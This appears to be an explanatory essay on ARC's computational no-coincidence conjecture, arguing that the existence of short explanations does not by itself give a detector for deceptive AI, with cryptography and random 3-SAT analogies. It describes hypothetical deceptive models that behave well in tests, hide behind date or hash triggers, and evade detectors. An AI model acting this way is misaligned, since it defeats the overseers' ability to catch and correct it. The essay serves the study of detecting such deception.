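# Existence versus efficient discovery of explanations in guarantees that AI deception will be detected

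## What is an explanation conjecture, and how could it help to detect deception?

An explanation conjecture is a mathematical claim that very surprising behaviour in a computation always has a short explanation. Here, an explanation is a string of symbols, π, that identifies the structure responsible for the behaviour. A fast program must be able to check π, but people need not be able to read it. The best-known conjecture of this kind comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human intentions. ARC is interested in neural networks. A trained network does things that no random network would do, nobody can say in detail how, and some of the ways it could go wrong would not show up in tests.

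### Why tests can miss a deceptive model

A deceptive model behaves well in training and testing because it expects this to serve other aims, and it would behave differently elsewhere. The running example in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI engineering assistant that proposes nothing dangerous during training, but looks for a chance to propose a doomsday device once the proposal would have real effects. The usual remedy for bad behaviour is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that trigger it and developers train the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. This helps only with inputs the red team can find.

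Jacob Hilton of ARC gives a simpler example in *Low probability estimation* (2025). He imagines a model that works out the current year from whatever documents it receives and behaves perfectly unless it concludes that the year is 2032, when it does something completely different. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details do not fit and conclude that this is a test. Random sampling would probably miss the failure too. If it occurs on one in ten billion inputs, a tester who runs the model a billion times has roughly a 10% chance of seeing it. Even such a rare failure matters, because its rate can rise steeply when the inputs change, as they would here in January 2032.

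Cryptography can make a trigger harder to test for. A hash function scrambles its input and is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. If a model misbehaves only on inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros, testers may have no feasible way to produce such an input, even if they know exactly what the trigger is.

Part of the problem already exists. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that current AI systems are fully aware when somebody is evaluating them. He adds that a model that simply wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation.

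### Reductions

Cryptographers have long had a similar difficulty, because they cannot test a cipher against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Instead, they prove a reduction, which is an argument that any failure of the system would violate a separate, named assumption.

Michael Rabin's 1979 cipher is a compact example. The recipient picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes only their product N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. Breaking the cipher means finding a square root of that remainder. Anyone with a machine that does this, by any method, can use it to find the secret primes. They pick a random number r, square it, and give the machine the remainder. A typical remainder has four square roots, in two pairs: r and −r, and some other number s and −s. The remainder doesn't reveal which root was squared, so half the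 time the machine returns one from the other pair. When it returns s, N divides (r − s)(r + s) without dividing either factor, so the greatest common divisor of r − s and N is one of the secret primes. For example, with N = 77 and r = 10, the machine receives 23. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

So anyone who breaks the cipher can factor N. If factoring large numbers is infeasible, this attack on the cipher is infeasible too.

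A guarantee about deception could have the same structure. The detection procedure corresponds to the cipher, a deceptive model that evades it to the codebreaker, and an explanation conjecture to the assumption about factoring. If every deceptive model that evaded detection had to be a surprising computation with no explanation, confidence in the conjecture would justify confidence in the detector. How useful such a proof would be depends on exactly what the conjecture states.

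### Gowers's principle

The idea behind ARC's conjecture comes from pure mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements*, considers why mathematicians are often confident of things they cannot prove. One example is the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024), a reply to Gowers, notes that computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which leaves infinitely many numbers unchecked. But an exception further out would be a bizarre coincidence unless something caused it, and nobody can see what the cause might be. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. If there is no reason for an exception to Goldbach, the principle implies that there is no exception.

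A reason in this sense need not be a proof. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025), Eric Neyman gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians can explain informally why this should happen, but the proof depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

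The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses a toy circuit to illustrate how an explanation can account for a behavior by degrees. The circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, takes eight bits, and seems always to output TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so if each output were a coin flip, the coincidence would amount to 256 bits of surprise. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs. Taking this into account reduces the total to about 107 bits, including one bit for the observation itself. A fuller explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, and anything OR its opposite is TRUE. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing else to explain. This final explanation is a proof, but the observation about the OR gate removed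 more than half of the surprise without being one.

Gowers applies the principle only to statements that are "sufficiently natural", and offers criteria for naturalness. The weights of a large neural network are hardly natural in the way that a statement about primes is. ARC's version replaces naturalness with a numerical measure of improbability, which makes it a bolder claim.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

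Neyman's formal version concerns reversible circuits. These are arrangements of logic gates in which different inputs always give different outputs, so that the circuit could run backwards. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm whose running time is at most some fixed power of the size of its input, that reads a circuit C and a string π and meets two conditions:

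- For every C with property P, there is a π that makes V accept, and its length is at most some fixed power of the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

How surprising is P? Computer scientists conjecture that random reversible circuits of modest depth look just like random shufflings of all the possible bit strings, so Neyman calculates as if C were one. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each lands on an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, approximately independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is therefore

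(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, there are about a million inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, and the probability that they all miss is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Even that is not quite outrageous enough, because there are so many circuits. In the distribution that Neyman gives as an example (n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits), there are roughly 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ circuits at n = 10, and many of them could have P by chance. But as n grows, the probability that a random circuit has P shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows, so from about n = 16 onward we would not expect even one circuit to have P by chance.

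Still, circuits with P do exist. The circuit that flips every bit has P, because it turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. Its structure is obvious, and the conjecture is that every other circuit with P also has some structure, perhaps far less obvious, that can be described in a short π.

ARC chose this odd-looking property mostly to avoid problems with a simpler one. It first considered circuits with a single output bit that always output 1, but a verifier could handle those without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also nearly always compute a constant, so there was nothing surprising to explain. With P, sampling is useless for large n, because a random input ending in zeros violates the property with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. ARC would revise the statement again if somebody found another trick of this sort. The hope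 is that π will describe structure in the circuit, but the formal conjecture doesn't require it to.

### What the 99% is doing

V may accept a circuit for which P is false, provided that this happens for at most 1% of random circuits, and a verifier that satisfies the conjecture has to make some of these mistakes. Some circuits leave their first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n without any discernible pattern. For such a circuit, there are only 2ⁿ relevant cases, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit. On average there is one hit, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. The circuits with no hits have P, but their only structure is the untouched bits, which the other 63% share. V must accept every circuit that has P, so the untouched bits alone ought to be enough for it to accept, and it will then wrongly accept the other 63% too. These mistakes barely count toward the 1%, since hardly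 any random circuit leaves n bits alone.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture becomes one that most complexity theorists reject. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast program can check. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Can this circuit ever output 1?" is in NP, because an input that makes the circuit output 1 is a certificate. Nobody knows a general kind of short certificate for the claim that a circuit never outputs 1.

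Deciding P is at least as hard as settling that second claim. Neyman takes an ordinary circuit C with n input bits and builds a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If C(x) = 1, then C′ changes nothing. If C(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. Set z to all zeros, and the output ends in zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. So P(C′) holds exactly when C is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip. The conclusion in the main text, that deciding P is coNP-hard, is right.)

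Suppose V never made a mistake, so that every circuit with P had some π and no circuit without P had one. Each π would certify P, constructions like the one above would give every problem in coNP certificates, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists. The 100% must be a percentage of the circuits that lack P, because circuits with P must keep their explanations. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, states the 99% clause the same way. It also proves that, under an additional assumption, the 99% could rise to any figure below 100%, though the bound on the verifier's running time grows steeply as the figure rises.

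Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. When researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) generated small circuits with property P, they could easily see the structure behind it, but small circuits are weak evidence about large ones. The follow-up leans towards the conjecture being false. A refutation would be a remarkable theorem, since it would imply NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. ARC staff suspect that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. They think somebody could still find a specific V that probably works.

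### Carrying the idea over to neural networks

The surprising property of a trained network is its low loss, which means that it predicts far better than a random network. Measuring how surprising a property is requires a baseline, which for reversible circuits was a random shuffling. But many random neural networks give similar outputs on different inputs, so multiplying probabilities as above would be a mistake.

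Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out when the problem goes away. Each layer of a network applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to its internal values. For very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, they show that outputs on different inputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard Gaussian distribution, E[σ(z)] = 0. If two inputs are uncorrelated at one layer, their correlation at the next is E[σ]²/E[σ²], which stays at zero only if the mean is zero. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, has a positive mean, so the outputs of a deep ReLU network grow more and more alike. The function tanh has zero mean, as does ReLU with 1/√(2π) subtracted.

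On this basis they propose a neural version of the conjecture, which replaces the circuit with a random tanh network with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. Property P now holds if no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate. The two conditions on V stay the same.

As printed, this property is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of inputs with such an output is one, and if outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks would have P. The same arithmetic applies to the circuit with n untouched bits. No verifier could accept every network with P and still reject 99% of random networks. This looks easy to fix. If only half of the coordinates had to be negative, the chance that no input qualifies would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

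Other limits are harder to remove. Dunbar and Aaronson establish only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small, and they are agnostic on whether their conjecture is true. They say that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and one should expect to find them inside AI models. Neither conjecture covers the networks that matter for safety, which are trained and whose surprising property is low loss. The belief that an explanation exists for these networks still rests on Gowers's informal principle.

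### Two ways to use an explanation

Suppose that developers did have an explanation of a model's behaviour. ARC has described two ways to turn it into a test for deception.

One use of an explanation is to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to happen. This requires a catastrophe detector, which is a program that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, and a distribution of inputs. An estimator, G, then takes the model and the explanation π as input and predicts the probability of a catastrophic output. In a hypothetical example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), analysis of the detector shows that it fires only when three conditions all hold, and analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds one time in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating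 this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

The saving is useful only if the structural claim behind it is true. If a single hidden check, such as "is it 2032 yet?", switches on all three conditions together, the true probability is about one in a million. An explanation that left out this check would be misleading, because its estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

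ARC therefore wants the estimator to be mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the model's internal structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a model takes n-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would guess that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred outputs it observed and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. ARC conjectures that, with a good enough explanation, such an estimator can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's account from 2026, extends the rule against generalising from tested cases to the model's parts and anything derived from them.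 The rule is this strict because a deceptive model's tested behaviour is unrepresentative by design.

The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate of a model's catastrophe rate on test inputs could distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. It reasons that even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will sometimes mistake a test for real use, so its catastrophe rate on test inputs is small but above zero. A benign model almost never causes a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated and take deliberate effort. This approach requires a detector that the model cannot fool, and a model cleverer than the detector might fool it.

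The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that the usual mechanism did not produce. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, introduces it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond always appears to stay put because it does, and π might describe how the model gets that picture from light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. Then a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts the same picture as before, but π no longer accounts for it, because the picture is now the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

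The application to deception is similar. Suppose a model that predicts videos secretly wants to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately, because its survival depends on that. After deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The model uses much of the same machinery in both periods, but its outputs vary with what it believes about the scene during training, and with which answer is strategically useful afterwards. A detector that could tell those two sources of variation apart would flag the betrayal, and the developers could shut the system down and retrain it. Unlike a probability estimate, this method flags a problem only once the bad input has arrived, which may be too late in some situations. It is also the less developed of the two methods, since nobody has yet stated it as a well-defined conjecture.

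Both methods assume that we already have π. The estimator reads it, and the anomaly detector checks new outputs against it. Neyman's conjecture, even in a version for trained networks, would guarantee only that π exists. *Returning to ARC* treats the existence of explanations and the tractability of finding them as separate bets. Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at less than 50-50. If good explanations exist but finding them is intractable, is their existence enough for either method to work?

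## Why does the existence of a short explanation not give a detector?

It isn't enough. The argument that it would be is tempting, though, and the mistake is easy to miss until each step has its own line:

1. The model has behaved well in every test, and this is far too surprising to be chance.
2. So there is a short string π that explains the good behaviour.
3. π reveals whether the cause is honest (the model does what its developers want) or deceptive (the model knows that they are watching).
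4. So the developers learn which it is, and no deceptive model goes undetected.

Line 4 does not follow, because it requires the developers to have π and line 2 is only about what exists. To be valid, the argument would need an extra line, "the developers have π", which an explanation conjecture does not support.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself distinguishes between the existence of π and the ability to find it. Its 2022 outline of anomaly detection lists finding π as a separate step. In a 2025 post for ARC, Neyman concedes that a conjecture about existence alone is, on its face, not very useful, because it gives no way to find π.

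### Honest and deceptive models both have explanations

Line 2 applies equally to deceptive and honest models. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu of ARC described an AI that constantly checks whether it would get away with murder, and finds that it would only after deployment. This model's clean training record has an explanation, but so does that of a model with no wish to murder anyone, so learning that an explanation exists doesn't help developers tell which model they have.

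In a discussion of the circuit conjecture posted by the Alignment Research Center, one participant made a similar point using the digits of pi. Suppose that 11% of the first million digits were 3s, about 33 standard deviations above the 10% expected by chance. By induction, we would expect the excess to continue. The no-coincidence principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which may or may not apply to later digits, and nobody could be sure whether it does until they found it. Similarly, a model's behaviour in deployment can differ from its behaviour in tests.

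Line 3 is also doubtful. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano describes a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. As with the diamond in the vault, a useful explanation has to show whether the model predicts a real smiling face or tampering with the camera. A cruder π might account for the predicted smiling faces without distinguishing these cases, and an existence claim is true if V accepts any π, even a crude one. The reversible circuits that leave n bits unchanged have the same problem, since the same π fits both circuits with property P and circuits without it.

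Christiano said that finding sufficiently specific explanations was the main technical risk in ARC's plan at the time. He had some intuition for why the other steps should be possible, but no simple story about why this one should be tractable.

### Trying every string

The existence claim does give the developers a detector of sorts, whose only flaw is the amount of computation it needs. Suppose they know V, and they know that any explanation is at most 1,000 bits long. They can then run V on every string up to that length. If V rejects them all, the circuit lacks P, because the conjecture guarantees an accepted string for every circuit that has P. If V accepts one, the circuit either has P or has some structure that could have produced it.

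A thousand-bit explanation is short, about 125 characters of plain text, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10³⁰¹. A billion machines, each testing a billion strings a second, would need roughly 3 × 10²⁷⁵ years to test them all. Machines a million times as fast could handle explanations only 20 bits longer in the same time.

For ARC's reversible circuits, this search takes more computation than checking for P without the conjecture. With n = 10, the example circuits have 1,000 gates, and listing which function each gate computes takes about 15,000 bits. Neyman expects explanations to be roughly as long as the circuit's description, so 1,000 bits is an optimistic estimate. But running the circuit on the roughly one million inputs that end in ten zeros is enough to settle whether it has P. As n grows, the number of gates grows much faster than the length of an input, so trying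 every input still takes less computation.

The number of candidates is far larger for neural networks. In a 2026 reply to David Matolcsi's critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Christiano wrote that ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters for a structured network of a trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the number of candidate strings would have nearly five trillion digits.

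Another difficulty is that V only accepts or rejects. It can reject a string that is one bit away from a good explanation just as it rejects gibberish, so its output doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes the hoped-for remedy as a loss function that scores the quality of an explanation, so that an algorithm can improve the explanation gradually while the model trains. In a 2022 post, ARC argued that a formal definition of "explanation" and a verifier would at least turn the task into a well-posed search problem, which would be progress in a field where people struggle even to define what they want. ARC also granted in that post that a well-posed problem can still be intractable.

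ARC's conjecture about matching sampling does not require the estimator G to check that π is accurate, so exhaustive search may not work. Someone who fed G every possible string would get many different estimates and have no way to pick the right one.

### Why an undetected model contradicts nothing

The hoped-for guarantee was a reduction, in which a deceptive model that escaped detection would violate the conjecture. For simplicity, take a version of the conjecture that covers trained models. The two statements that are supposed to clash are then:

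- **Conjecture:** for every model M with the surprising behaviour, there is a short π such that V accepts (M, π).
- **Undetected model:** the detector ran on M until its budget ran out and did not produce such a π.

A short explanation can exist even if a detector fails to find it. The contrapositive of the conjecture is that if no short π makes V accept, then M lacks the surprising behaviour. To use this to show that M lacks the behaviour, the developers would have to rule out every short string. A detector that tries 10¹⁵ strings of 1,000 bits has ruled out about one part in 10²⁸⁶ of the strings of that length. A cleverer detector would try more promising strings, but if it found nothing, a string that V accepts could still exist.

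Rabin's cipher does not have this problem because its security rests on the assumption that no feasible procedure can find the prime factors of a product of two large primes. A machine that breaks the cipher would supply such a procedure and so contradict the assumption. If Rabin had assumed only that the factors exist, breaking the cipher would not have contradicted his assumption.

A working reduction for deception would likewise need an assumption about finding explanations, such as "algorithm A produces a sufficiently specific π for every model in this class, within this amount of computation". A deceptive model in that class that escaped a detector built on A would refute this assumption. But the assumption is different from the no-coincidence conjecture and needs its own evidence, because Gowers's principle is about whether reasons exist and has no bearing on how long it would take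 to find them.

The Hadamard conjecture is that, for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s of that width in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Matolcsi reports that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but that people at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found. Matolcsi considers this an uncomfortable foundation for an alignment agenda. Believers in the principle can always reply, without contradiction, that the explanation exists but hasn't been found. They can say the same when a detector fails to explain a deceptive model, so that failure can't refute the principle either.

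### Verifier, explanation, search algorithm

The circuit conjecture is that there is a verifier V such that, for every circuit C with property P, there is a π that makes V accept. The same V must work for every circuit, so researchers would need to discover it only once. But π can depend on C, so each new circuit may need a new one.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center suspect that the standard axioms cannot settle the conjecture, so even the first discovery might never come with a proof. A guarantee would then rest on a V that probably works but nobody has proved to work. This is not necessarily a fatal problem, since widely used cryptography relies on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved either.

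It would be difficult to show that such a V fails, however. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's conjecture pointed out that anyone giving a counterexample would have to prove that every circuit in some infinite family has P, and that this proof, with minor changes, could serve as the π for each circuit. The reply was that the objection applies only to constructive proofs. A mathematician might still prove that every V misses some circuit without identifying which one.

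A detector also needs a fast algorithm that finds π, and the same algorithm must work for every model in the class. If each model could have its own algorithm, this requirement would add nothing to the claim that a short π exists, because for any single model there is always a fast program that has π stored inside it and prints it.

Under ARC's findable version of its sampling conjecture, every training algorithm T has a corresponding explaining algorithm E. E receives the same random seed as T, takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and outputs a π that is good enough for G on average over seeds. Because E has to work across many seeds, it can't just have one answer stored inside it. But a different training algorithm may need a different E, and the conjecture is only that a suitable E exists, so somebody would still have to write it.

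Researchers outside ARC also rely on existence claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which they regard as necessary for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks from their internals. The principle seems necessary but not sufficient, because explanations may exist without anyone being able to find them.

### What an estimator returns when the explanation is missing

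Anomaly detection cannot start without the explanation π, so developers who lack it will know that they have no detector. An estimator is more likely to mislead them, because it can return a number even with a poor explanation or none.

Suppose the function of n-bit inputs that gave 1 on all hundred inputs G tried also gives 1 on every other input. Its true average is then 1. Without an explanation of this, G's rules require it to return 100/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Neyman expects a short explanation to exist for any function that always outputs 1, but G cannot return 1 until it is given that explanation.

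The value of the hundred observations depends on π. Suppose π establishes that only the first ten bits of the input affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and if the hundred inputs cover a hundred of them, the estimate rises to 100/1,024, or about 0.1. If G had time to check all 1,024, it would get the answer exactly right. If π establishes that the output never depends on the input, a single observation is enough.

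Let an output of 1 stand for a catastrophe. Nobody would believe an estimate of 8 × 10⁻²⁹ after seeing a hundred catastrophes in a hundred tests. The danger is a rare catastrophe, such as one that a hidden trigger causes in one output in a billion. A hundred tests will almost certainly look fine, and because G has no explanation of the trigger, its estimate comes from the rest of its explanation and might be, say, 10⁻¹⁸. The tests and the structural analysis then support the same wrong conclusion. If people use the model a billion times a day, the estimate implies one catastrophe in about three million years, while the true rate is one a day.

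Falling back on a default is often the right thing to do. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview gives the example of estimating how many of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. A mechanistic estimator can assume that the scores average out to zero and that one number's score carries no information about another's. Each number it checks then shifts the estimate by only about a billionth. This works well because the true average is very close to zero. The overview acknowledges that such an estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions were false, and ARC's position is that some piece of advice would then repair it. But nothing in the number that G returns shows that the advice is missing.

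ARC's standard of accuracy would not necessarily expose the mistake either. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an essay on the agenda, uses a lock that opens on a single combination. Someone who guesses that the chance of opening it is zero has done no work and is very nearly right. The same thing happens with catastrophes. Say that the true probability is p and that G has the time it would take to run the model m times. The simplest form of the sampling conjecture requires G's squared error to be no more than the expected squared error from m random samples, which is p(1 − p)/m. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p². It meets the requirement whenever

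p² ≤ p(1 − p)/m, or equivalently m ≤ (1 − p)/p.

When p is one in a billion, an estimate of zero is accurate enough for any budget up to about a billion runs, which is roughly when random testing would start to find catastrophes. ARC knows that matching sampling is too weak for its purposes. It hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure for π to describe, but this depends on G having π.

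A partly finished explanation can cause the same trouble as a missing one. In the plan that Matolcsi describes, the search has a fixed computing budget and works first on whatever is easiest to explain and scores as most important. The hope was that it would explain every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception before the budget ran out. If it didn't, G would receive a π that was accurate about nearly everything except a part that could hide deception. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer plans to ration explanations in this way. It now wants one π that covers all the structure a network has learned, and it leaves G to handle the unstructured details using its own running time. This would solve the problem if the search succeeded, but it also makes the search harder.

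In comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how a successful estimator would behave. Its users would ask how likely something is to look horribly wrong if they investigate a particular incident, and the probability would spike when the model started trying to take over. The spike comes from the part of π that describes how the model attempts a takeover. Without that part, the probability could stay low.

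### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that neural networks are explainable could mean any of the four claims in the table below. The strongest is that one algorithm can explain every model from its finished weights. This implies that explanations can also be found given a training transcript, the full record of a training run, since the algorithm could ignore the transcript. If explanations can be found with a transcript for every training method, they can also be found for typical random networks, because a training method may pick weights at random. Finding explanations for typical models implies that explanations exist for those models, but not that they exist for every model.

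The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best results so far concern random networks, so they are weak evidence about how hard explanations are to find. In Neyman's formulation for ARC, π "might as well be empty" for such networks because they have no learned structure to point out. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what the program does. ARC acknowledges in its overview that if somebody could scramble a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case.

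| Claim | What it asserts | How a deceptive model could still escape | Current standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Every model in the class has a short, adequate π | Nobody finds its π | Unproved; "very likely" according to Christiano in *Returning to ARC* |
| Finding for typical models | One fast algorithm finds π for most models drawn at random | It is one of the exceptions, which is plausible because deceptive models are not random | ARC has estimators that compete with sampling on some random networks, where π can be empty |
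| Finding given the training transcript | For each training method, some algorithm that follows the run finds π at a comparable cost | The algorithm fails on that particular run, or the transcript is incomplete | Unproved; Christiano puts the tractability of finding explanations for neural networks at less than 50-50 |
| Finding for every model from its weights alone | One fast algorithm finds π for any finished model | It could not, provided that π is specific enough to expose deception | Probably false, if cryptographers are right about scrambled programs |

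## What does computer science know about things that exist but are hard to find?

Computer scientists know of many objects that certainly exist but that nobody can find in a reasonable time. The most familiar are the prime factors of a large number.

### Factoring

Every composite number has a prime factor, because its smallest divisor above 1 must be prime. Anyone can check a proposed factor with one division. Computer scientists call finding such a factor a total search problem, meaning that every input has a solution and a fast program can check any proposed solution.

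A short calculation can prove that a number has factors without revealing what they are. By a theorem of Fermat's, if N is an odd prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 77 the remainder is 9, so 77 is not prime, and the calculation never uses its factors, 7 and 11. Tests of this type stay fast for numbers with hundreds of digits, but finding the factors becomes slow. Similarly, developers who relied on an explanation conjecture would expect the explanation π to exist but might have no fast way to find it.

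The standard method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition used it to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and required no new algorithm. The same month, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored the somewhat larger RSA-896 with help from Claude, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). The RSA-2048 keys that protect much of the web have 617 digits.

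The proven bounds on factoring may have improved too. Mathematicians write the time needed to factor a number N as roughly e raised to the power (ln N)^a, leaving out smaller terms, where a = 1 means time exponential in the number of digits and a = 0 means polynomial time. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a bound with a = 1/2. In November 2026 Google published a paper by Cogentic, its system of AI agents, with a claimed proof that lowers this to 1/3. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the proof still needed examination, and Google had not yet released the files needed to check it by computer. The number field sieve already seemed to run at 1/3, but its analysis depends on unproved assumptions. If the new proof is correct, the proven bound now matches what the sieve seems to achieve in practice, but 1/3 is still well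 short of polynomial time.

The restriction to ordinary computers matters because Peter Shor's algorithm from the 1990s would factor numbers quickly on a large quantum computer, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains. Nobody has published a fast classical method for factoring, but someone may have an unpublished one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed in December 2026 that somebody had made a new, valid discovery affecting encryption algorithms now in use, but it would not identify the algorithms, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

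### Random formulas with short refutations

Random 3-SAT is a closer parallel to the no-coincidence conjecture because it concerns short certificates that something does not exist, and because it deals with typical objects rather than specially chosen ones.

A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true, as in "x or not-y or z". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every clause. A random clause rules out one assignment in eight, so the expected number of assignments that survive m clauses is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m. Once m is above about 5.2n, this number shrinks toward zero as n grows, and nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. But it's hard to certify that a particular formula is unsatisfiable, since there are 2ⁿ assignments to rule out.

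Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006), in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*, distinguish two versions of refutation, which correspond to a finding claim and an existence claim. Deterministic refutation requires a fast algorithm that recognises most random unsatisfiable formulas and never labels a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Nondeterministic refutation requires only that most of these formulas have a short witness that a fast algorithm can check, whether or not a fast algorithm can find it. They proved that such witnesses exist for almost all random formulas with n variables and more than some constant times n^1.4 clauses. The fast refutation algorithms of the time needed about n^1.5 clauses.

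The witness combines two facts that can't both be true of a satisfiable formula. The first is that any satisfying assignment must make an odd number of literals true, either one or three, in nearly every clause. In a random formula with m clauses, each variable appears about as often negated as not, so any assignment makes about half of the 3m literals true, or 1.5m. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records which variables appear together, and with which signs, limits the clauses containing both true and false literals to about three quarters of the total. A satisfying assignment must therefore make all three literals true in at least about a quarter of the clauses, which uses 0.75m true literals. That leaves about 0.75m true literals for the other 0.75m clauses, and each of those clauses needs at least one, so nearly all of them have exactly one.

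The other fact is that some small groups of clauses cannot all have an odd number of true literals. Here is a group of four:

- a or b or c
- a or d or e
- b or d or f
- c or e or not-f

Each variable appears twice. The variables a to e each contribute either zero or two true literals, and f contributes exactly one because one of its appearances is negated, so the total number of true literals is odd. If all four clauses had an odd number of true literals, the total would be even. At least one clause must therefore have an even number of true literals.

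The witness is a large collection of such groups. With around n^1.4 clauses, the collection has about n^1.4 groups, each containing about n^0.2 clauses, and no clause belongs to more than about n^0.2 of them. At least n^1.4/n^0.2 = n^1.2 clauses must then break the pattern. A satisfying assignment also permits about n^1.2 exceptions, but if the constant in front of n^1.4 is large enough, the required exceptions outnumber the permitted ones, so the formula has no satisfying assignment.

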